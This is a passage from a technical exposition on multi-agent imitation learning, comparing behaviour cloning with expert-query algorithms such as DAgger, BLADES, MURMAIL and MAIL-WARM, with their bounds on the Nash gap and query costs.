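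If the features are the same for every state-action pair, C_φ,max takes its smallest value, 1, but the linearity assumption then holds only if the next state never depends on the current state or action. Good features capture what affects transitions and rewards without separating states that behave alike.

Viano and colleagues compared three sets of features on the 3 × 3 grid. Cloning failed with 288 features, one for each combination of a joint position and an action. It also failed with 80 features describing the players' relative positions, even though it fitted the training data perfectly. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the Nash gap went to zero. Having few features is therefore not enough by itself. From the two failures, they infer that C_φ,max is large for the first two sets, but they did not compute it independently.

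### Exploring poorly covered features

When no suitable features are known, Viano and colleagues query an expert. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, holds one player to the expert's policy and lets the other explore. The explorer ignores the game's rewards and instead receives a bonus of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for each state-action pair, where Λ now sums φφᵀ over the data collected so far. The bonus is largest for feature directions that are rare in the data, and it shrinks as they become more common. The algorithm records the expert's action in every state visited. It then swaps the players' roles and repeats the process, and finally clones each player's policy from its expert's recorded actions.

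After K episodes of exploration, the largest value of √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v) that any deviator can produce is of order 1/√K. Reaching a Nash gap of ε therefore takes on the order of H⁷d⁴B⁴/ε² expert queries, a number that does not depend on a coverage coefficient or on the number of states. On the grid, the algorithm brought the gap close to zero with both feature sets on which cloning had failed, and it did so faster with the 80 relational features than with the 288 individual ones.

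For larger games, a variant called DQN-Explore-BC takes its features from the last layer of a neural network that predicts future exploration bonuses. It reduced the Nash gap in Tic-Tac-Toe, while cloning with a neural network did not. Finding exact Nash gaps in Connect4 requires too much computation, so Viano and colleagues measured how often the learned first player won against an approximate best response and against a perfect solver with increasing amounts of noise.

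| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The first player can force a win in Connect4, so an unexploitable policy would score 1.00 in every row. DQN-Explore-BC is much harder to beat than the clone but still far from equilibrium. The expert in these tests was a solver that could handle any number of queries, which a human expert could not.

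### Games in which the expert's own states are enough

Cloning can succeed even when C_max is infinite. The three-state game with −12 replaced by 0 is an example. If player 1 always chose a₂, s₃ would be exactly as good for player 2 as s₂, so going to s₃ is still a best response to some policy and C_max is still infinite. But player 2 can never earn more than 0 in s₃, so the clone's coin toss there does not give player 2 a profitable deviation, and the clone's Nash gap is 0.

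In this version, both expert policies are dominant strategies, the case in which Bergerault and colleagues need no coverage. The reason becomes clear when we compare the deviator with the expert. Let π be the cloned joint policy of n players and π_i′ the best response of player i to the other clones. The expert's policy for player i is also a best response, so J_i(π_i′, π_{−i}) = J_i(π_i^E, π_{−i}), and the gain from deviating is

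J_i(π_i′, π_{−i}) − J_i(π) = [J_i(π_i^E, π_{−i}) − J_i(π^E)] + [J_i(π^E) − J_i(π)].

Both brackets compare a policy with the full expert policy π^E, so the performance difference lemma can be applied using only states that π^E visits. The policies differ in n − 1 players in the first bracket and n players in the second. If each player's error on the expert's states is at most ε, measured without the factor ½, the gain is at most (2n − 1)ε/(1−γ)², slightly below the earlier bound of 2nε/(1−γ)².

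Best-response continuity extends the argument to other games. If π_i^E is no longer a best response to the clones, π_i′ replaces it in the first bracket. The distance between these two policies on the expert's states produces the extra term δ(ε) in the earlier bound. This term does not vanish in the original three-state game, because player 2's best response in s₁ switches from b₁ to b₂ even when the clone matches the expert perfectly on s₁ and s₂.

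Bergerault and colleagues argue that standard regularisation encourages continuity. A common form rewards players for randomising, which makes their choices change gradually. Suppose two options are worth 0 and one improves to 0.1. With a bonus equal to the entropy of the choice, the probability that a player chooses the better option rises only from 0.5 to 0.525. Without the bonus, the player would always choose it.

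Regularised experts also try every action occasionally, but this may not provide much coverage. In the original three-state game, going to s₃ lowers player 2's reward by 1. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the expert would go there about once in 22,000 episodes, so C_max would be finite but around 22,000. A larger weight improves coverage but moves the expert's play further from an equilibrium of the original game.

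### Estimating C_max in practice

An offline imitator generally cannot compute C_max. Best responses depend on rewards it does not observe, and the ratios depend on what the expert would do in states the expert may never have visited. Even someone who knows the whole game must search over every policy the learner might output. Freihaut and colleagues give C_max for the three-state game but find it challenging to calculate even on the 3 × 3 grid. Bergerault and colleagues call their coefficient intractable in general games. They also prove that, even with known rewards and transitions, there is in general no efficient way to compute a tight lower bound on the Nash gap from a given imitation error.

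A simulator makes it easier to check whether a player can leave the recorded states by deviating. In each recorded state, one replaces a single player's action with each alternative, keeps the other players' recorded actions, and checks whether the next state also appears in the demonstrations. If it always does, no sequence of deviations by a single player can reach an unrecorded state. For a deterministic expert on the grid, this takes at most 72 × 2 × 3 = 432 trials. Passing the check rules out an infinite density ratio but doesn't show how large the ratio is.

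The grid experiment with a single deterministic equilibrium would fail this check. Both players start three moves from the goal, so the demonstrations contain at most four of the 72 joint positions, and a player who takes a different route soon leaves them. But failing the check doesn't prove that a clone is exploitable, because the unrecorded state might be like the yard, where a deviator has nothing to gain. To find out whether it is, the learner would need to know the rewards there.

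## Asking the expert instead of assuming coverage

If nobody ever breaks into the warehouse, the demonstrations don't show which room the guard would lock. A learner that can query the expert during training can stage a break-in and ask the guard which room to lock. Viano and colleagues consider this access much more powerful than a fixed dataset, because the learner can ask about states the expert never visits. The learner still has to decide which states to visit and how many questions to ask in each.

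### DAgger, for a single learner

In DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, the expert labels the states the learner reaches with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. The expert controls the system in the first round, and the current policy controls it in later rounds. The expert can also take over for a random fraction of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't collect labels for states a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the expert has control only in the first round, often works best.

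In the earlier example of the 100-step trip, the learner had to choose between policy A, which never leaves the side street, and policy B, which takes a wrong turn on 0.2% of its main-road steps. A hundred expert trips contain only about 10 steps on the side street, so cloning picks A. A hundred trips driven by A add about 990 more, each labeled "main" by the expert. Policy A is now wrong on 5% of the combined data and B on about 0.2%, so the learner switches to B. ALICE reached the same result by reweighting, but DAgger would work even if the expert had never been on the side street.

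The guarantee comes from online learning. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any one policy achieves on all the states visited in N rounds. Retraining on all the data is a no-regret method, so for a strongly convex loss the N policies' average error on their own states exceeds ε_N by a term of order 1/N, up to logarithms. At least one policy has an error no higher than this average. By the bound εuH, after about uH rounds that policy loses at most uHε_N plus a constant. This assumes unlimited trips in each round; with only a few, the guarantee takes on the order of u²H² rounds. For u = 2 and H = 100, the two round counts are 200 and 40,000, ignoring constants.

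However, DAgger doesn't solve the warehouse problem. The learner's intruder copies the expert and stays out, so the guard never has to choose a room and the learner never queries the expert about that choice. Learning which room the expert would choose requires someone to deviate from the expert's behavior during training.

### BLADES: ask under every deviation

Tang and colleagues extend DAgger to games with an algorithm called BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions). In each round, it runs the current policy once for every agent and every allowed deviation, and asks the expert for a recommendation in each state the agents reach. It then updates the policy with a no-regret algorithm on the loss

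max_i max_{φ_i} E_{s∼d^{π̂,φ_i}}[ TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ],

where π̂ is the current policy. This is the loss that MALICE estimates by reweighting demonstrations. Here the states come directly from the deviations, so there is no density ratio and no need for β-coverage. As with MALICE, a final loss of at most ε keeps the regret gap to order εuH.

Tang and colleagues don't say how many questions it takes to reach a given ε. Like MALICE, BLADES loops over all deviations in every round, but in BLADES each one also takes up the expert's time. In the earlier example with ten states and 2 × 10¹⁴ deviations per agent, a single round would take more than six million years if the expert gave one answer per deviation and one answer per second.

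Most of those questions would be repeats, because the expert's recommendation depends only on the state. A deterministic expert has only ten different answers to give, and a learner that stored them all would not need to ask again. Later algorithms avoid the loop by choosing more carefully which deviation to run.

### MAIL-BRO: ask where a best response leads

Freihaut and colleagues published two such algorithms in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, both for two-player zero-sum games. The first, MAIL-BRO, assumes access to a best-response oracle, which takes one player's current policy and returns the opponent's best response to it. In each round, the learner's policy plays against this best response. The algorithm draws one state from the resulting play, asks the expert for one action there, and shifts the learner's probabilities towards that action. It does this for both players. After K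 rounds, it returns the policies from a randomly chosen round.

The training loss is the squared distance between the two action distributions, Σ_a (μ_E(a | s) − μ(a | s))², because a single sampled answer gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. After K rounds, the average squared distance is of order 1/√K. The Nash gap is bounded by the square root of that average, so it is of order K^(−1/4). Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of

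|S|A² / ((1−γ)⁴ε⁴)

expert answers and as many calls to the oracle, up to logarithms.

Unlike the learner, the oracle has to know the rewards. In the warehouse, the oracle would be a burglar who knows where the goods are and tests each new version of the guard.

### MURMAIL: ask where the learner disagrees most

The second algorithm, MURMAIL, replaces this opponent with one that doesn't require knowing the rewards. Freihaut and colleagues call the new opponent the maximum uncertainty response. It tries to reach states where the learner's policy is furthest from the expert's. No best response can lead to a larger average squared distance between the two policies, so keeping that distance small against this opponent also limits the Nash gap.

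Finding this opponent is a single-agent reinforcement-learning problem whose reward in state s is the squared distance there. The learner doesn't know that distance either, but it can estimate it by asking the expert for two independent actions, a and a′. The estimate is

1[a = a′] − 2μ(a | s) + Σ_b μ(b | s)²,

where the first term is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. On average, this equals the squared distance. For example, if the expert guard always locks the left room and the learner's guard tosses a coin, the two answers always agree and the estimate is 1 − 1 + ½ = ½. The exact value is (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½.

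The number of questions is much larger, because the reward changes whenever the learner's policy does and the search has to start again. MURMAIL needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds and about 1/ε⁴ steps of search in each, for a total of order

|S|⁴A⁵ / ((1−γ)¹²ε⁸).

Halving ε multiplies the number of questions by 256 for MURMAIL, compared with 16 for MAIL-BRO. Some of MURMAIL's questions are also wasted, because it may send the intruder to the fenced yard if the learner doesn't yet match the expert guard there, even though no rational intruder would go.

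### MAIL-WARM: explore first, then clone

In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues avoid the repeated search by separating exploration from imitation. Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, first builds a dataset covering every state a deviator could plausibly reach, then runs ordinary behaviour cloning on it.

In the 30-door corridor, MAIL-WARM fixes the guard to the expert's policy, which leaves a single-agent problem for the intruder. For every state s and step h, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise, then runs a standard exploration algorithm called EULER for N₀ episodes. EULER tries a slightly different policy in each episode. MAIL-WARM keeps all of these policies but makes them act uniformly at random from step h onwards. When the target is the vault at step 31, EULER gradually finds policies that go through all the doors.

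The algorithm repeatedly draws a stored policy at random, has it play a full episode as the intruder against the expert guard, and records the guard's actions. After N episodes, it has the expert play the intruder, explores with the guard, and records the intruder's actions in the same way. Finally, it clones each expert from its recorded actions.

The cloning bound holds for any distribution of recorded states, as long as no best response visits a state much more often than the recordings do. Freihaut and colleagues take the following limit on the ratio of these two frequencies from Jin and colleagues' (2020) work on reward-free exploration.

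Let m be the highest probability with which any intruder can reach state s at step h against the expert guard. If m is at least some threshold δ, and N₀ is at least of order |S|²AH⁴/δ (up to logarithms), the policies stored for this target reach it with probability at least m/2 on average. One of them is drawn with probability 1/(|S|H), and it then takes any given action with probability 1/A. The recordings therefore contain the pair (s, a) at step h with probability at least

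(1/(|S|H)) · (m/2) · (1/A) = m/(2|S|AH).

No deviator can exceed m, so the density ratio is at most 2|S|AH.

The corridor has 32 states (30 doors, the vault and the outside) and 31 steps, so there are 32 × 31 = 992 targets. At least one in 1,984 recorded episodes reaches the vault, compared with one in 1.07 billion demonstrations. The expert intruder's habits no longer affect how often the vault is reached, because someone else opens the doors.

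The argument fails for targets with m below δ, since the explorer may never find them. But no deviator can reach them often either. Freihaut and colleagues bound these targets' contribution to the error at each step by |S|Aδ. Each mistake lowers the return by at most order H, so over H steps these targets add at most about H²|S|Aδ to the Nash gap. Setting δ = ε/(|S|AH²) keeps this addition to order ε. A deviator can reach the vault with certainty, so it is not one of these states, even though the expert almost never goes there.

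Substituting 2|S|AH into the cloning bound gives N of order H⁶|S|³A³/ε² episodes, or H⁷|S|³A³/ε² expert answers. The exponent of ε can't be improved, because the earlier lower-bound argument about two nearly identical equilibria applies even in a one-state game, where coverage isn't an issue. With n players, the number of episodes is also multiplied by n⁴, but it doesn't grow exponentially with n.

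### Experiments comparing cloning with queries

In their May 2025 paper, Freihaut and colleagues compared cloning with MURMAIL in a simplified version of the game from their impossibility proof, with seven states, three actions per player and γ = 0.9. The game has two equilibrium routes, one of which passes through a state where an opponent can exploit a wrong policy. Coverage is best when the expert pair mixes the two routes equally. The deviation coefficient rises as the experts take the route through that state less often, and it becomes infinite if they never take it. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With an infinite coefficient, cloning failed however much data it had, while MURMAIL kept reducing the Nash gap. With a finite coefficient, cloning could succeed with less data than MURMAIL.

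Cloning was also faster in a randomly generated game with ten states, three actions per player and a uniformly random starting state. The uniform start gives every state a discounted probability of at least 0.1/10 = 0.01, so no density ratio can exceed 100.

The October paper adds a second query method, MAIL-WARM, and tests it and MURMAIL on the 3 × 3 grid race with 72 joint positions, where cloning had levelled off at a positive Nash gap. In ten runs with a pure equilibrium expert and ten with a mixed one, both methods' gaps kept falling as the number of expert queries grew. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

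These results support the ranking of the methods more strongly than the exact rates. Freihaut and colleagues replaced EULER with 100 iterations of Q-learning per target and sped up MURMAIL by averaging 100 updates at a time. They also count only states sampled from the finished dataset as queries, which appears to leave out the warm-up, when the expert has to play one side in every practice episode.

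### What the queries cost

The table gives the number of expert answers for each method, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses the size of the grid game, with an assumed horizon of 10 and ε = 0.1. For the discounted algorithms, H stands for 1/(1−γ). The published bound for cloning is in episodes, so the table shows it multiplied by H.

| Method | Expert answers | Grid-sized example |
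|---|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations | H⁵\|S\|A·C_max²/ε² | 3 × 10⁹ · C_max² |
| MAIL-BRO | H⁴\|S\|A²/ε⁴ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| MURMAIL | H¹²\|S\|⁴A⁵/ε⁸ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| MAIL-WARM, recorded episodes | H⁷\|S\|³A³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| MAIL-WARM, warm-up | H⁸\|S\|⁴A²/ε | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Cloning needs fewer answers than MAIL-WARM's recorded episodes when C_max, the largest density ratio that matters for a fixed dataset, is below about |S|AH (2,880 here). Including the warm-up raises the break-even point to about 12,500. In the corridor, C_max is about a billion, so MAIL-WARM needs far fewer answers than cloning.

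The headline figure of H⁷|S|³A³/ε² omits the warm-up. The warm-up term grows only as 1/ε, so it doesn't affect the rate for very small ε. At ε = 0.1, however, it is 18 times as large as the term the figure includes.

MAIL-BRO has a worse exponent than MAIL-WARM, but it needs far fewer expert queries in this example and would still need fewer for any ε above about 0.0002. An opponent who knows the rewards can greatly reduce the number of queries.

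At a million answers per second, the recorded episodes alone would take about 760 years. The proof makes this count larger than necessary. Cloning the guard requires coverage only of states, not of the intruder's actions, which reduces the ratio to 2|S|H. If we also sum the errors before factoring out the ratio, as in the rearranged cloning bound, the count falls to about H⁶|S|²A/ε², or 2 × 10¹² in the example. That is still far too many for a person to answer, and it excludes the warm-up.

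Real tasks can require far fewer questions than any of these bounds. The expert guard in the corridor always fastens the same lock, so a learner that walks through all 30 doors needs to ask only once. Freihaut and colleagues suggest starting MURMAIL from a cloned policy, so that most questions concern states missing from the demonstrations. They also suggest reusing the answers from the search when updating the policy. This breaks an assumption of their proof, but they expect little harm from it in practice. For games with too many states to list, the feature-based algorithm by Viano and colleagues has a bound that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

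### Who can answer, and how reliably

Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a kart-racing game and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros. In the experiments on two-player games, the expert was an equilibrium precomputed for every state. Such an expert can be queried any number of times, even in states it would never enter. Freihaut and colleagues acknowledge that many real applications have no expert to query.

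The expert also has to do more in MAIL-WARM than in DAgger and BLADES, where it only names actions. In MAIL-WARM, it has to play one side of the game for entire episodes, against an opponent that deliberately heads for unusual states. A human guard would have to play through thousands of staged break-ins, and with cars on a public road, some of the states would be too dangerous to visit outside a simulator.

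If the expert can read a description of a state and say what it would do there, nobody has to visit that state. For a deterministic expert whose policy doesn't change over time, 72 questions per player would be enough to learn the full policy in the grid game. This requires a complete list of states and an expert whose answers match what it would do.

A wrong answer about a rare state can cause a large loss. Suppose the expert guard names the wrong room 10% of the time. A learner that copies these answers perfectly loses 9.8 on average to an intruder who always breaks into the 100-step warehouse. If the errors are independent, asking nine times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 0.1% and the loss to about 0.09. Asking again doesn't help if the guard is mistaken about where the goods are. Taking the majority also fails when the expert randomises on purpose, because the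 learner then has to copy how often the expert gives each answer.

A person asked the same question twice may also repeat the first answer, but MURMAIL's estimate requires the two answers to be independent. Suppose the expert and the learner both choose between two actions with equal probability. The true distance is 0. If the second answer always repeats the first, the estimate is instead 1 − 1 + ½ = ½, so MURMAIL would keep returning to a state it has already learned.

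An expert may answer queries honestly and consistently but still have a bad policy. Queries reduce the gap between the learner's regret and the expert's, but not the expert's own regret. Demonstrations in which nobody deviates don't test how well the expert responds to deviations. For example, if an intruder stayed out during the demonstrations, the guard may have been good, or the intruder may have wrongly believed so.

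In the route app, the expert is an earlier version of the software, so it is easy to query. It will recommend a turn in any traffic situation a simulator can produce, including ones that no driver has ever caused. But determining whether those recommendations would discourage a selfish driver requires knowing what the drivers want.
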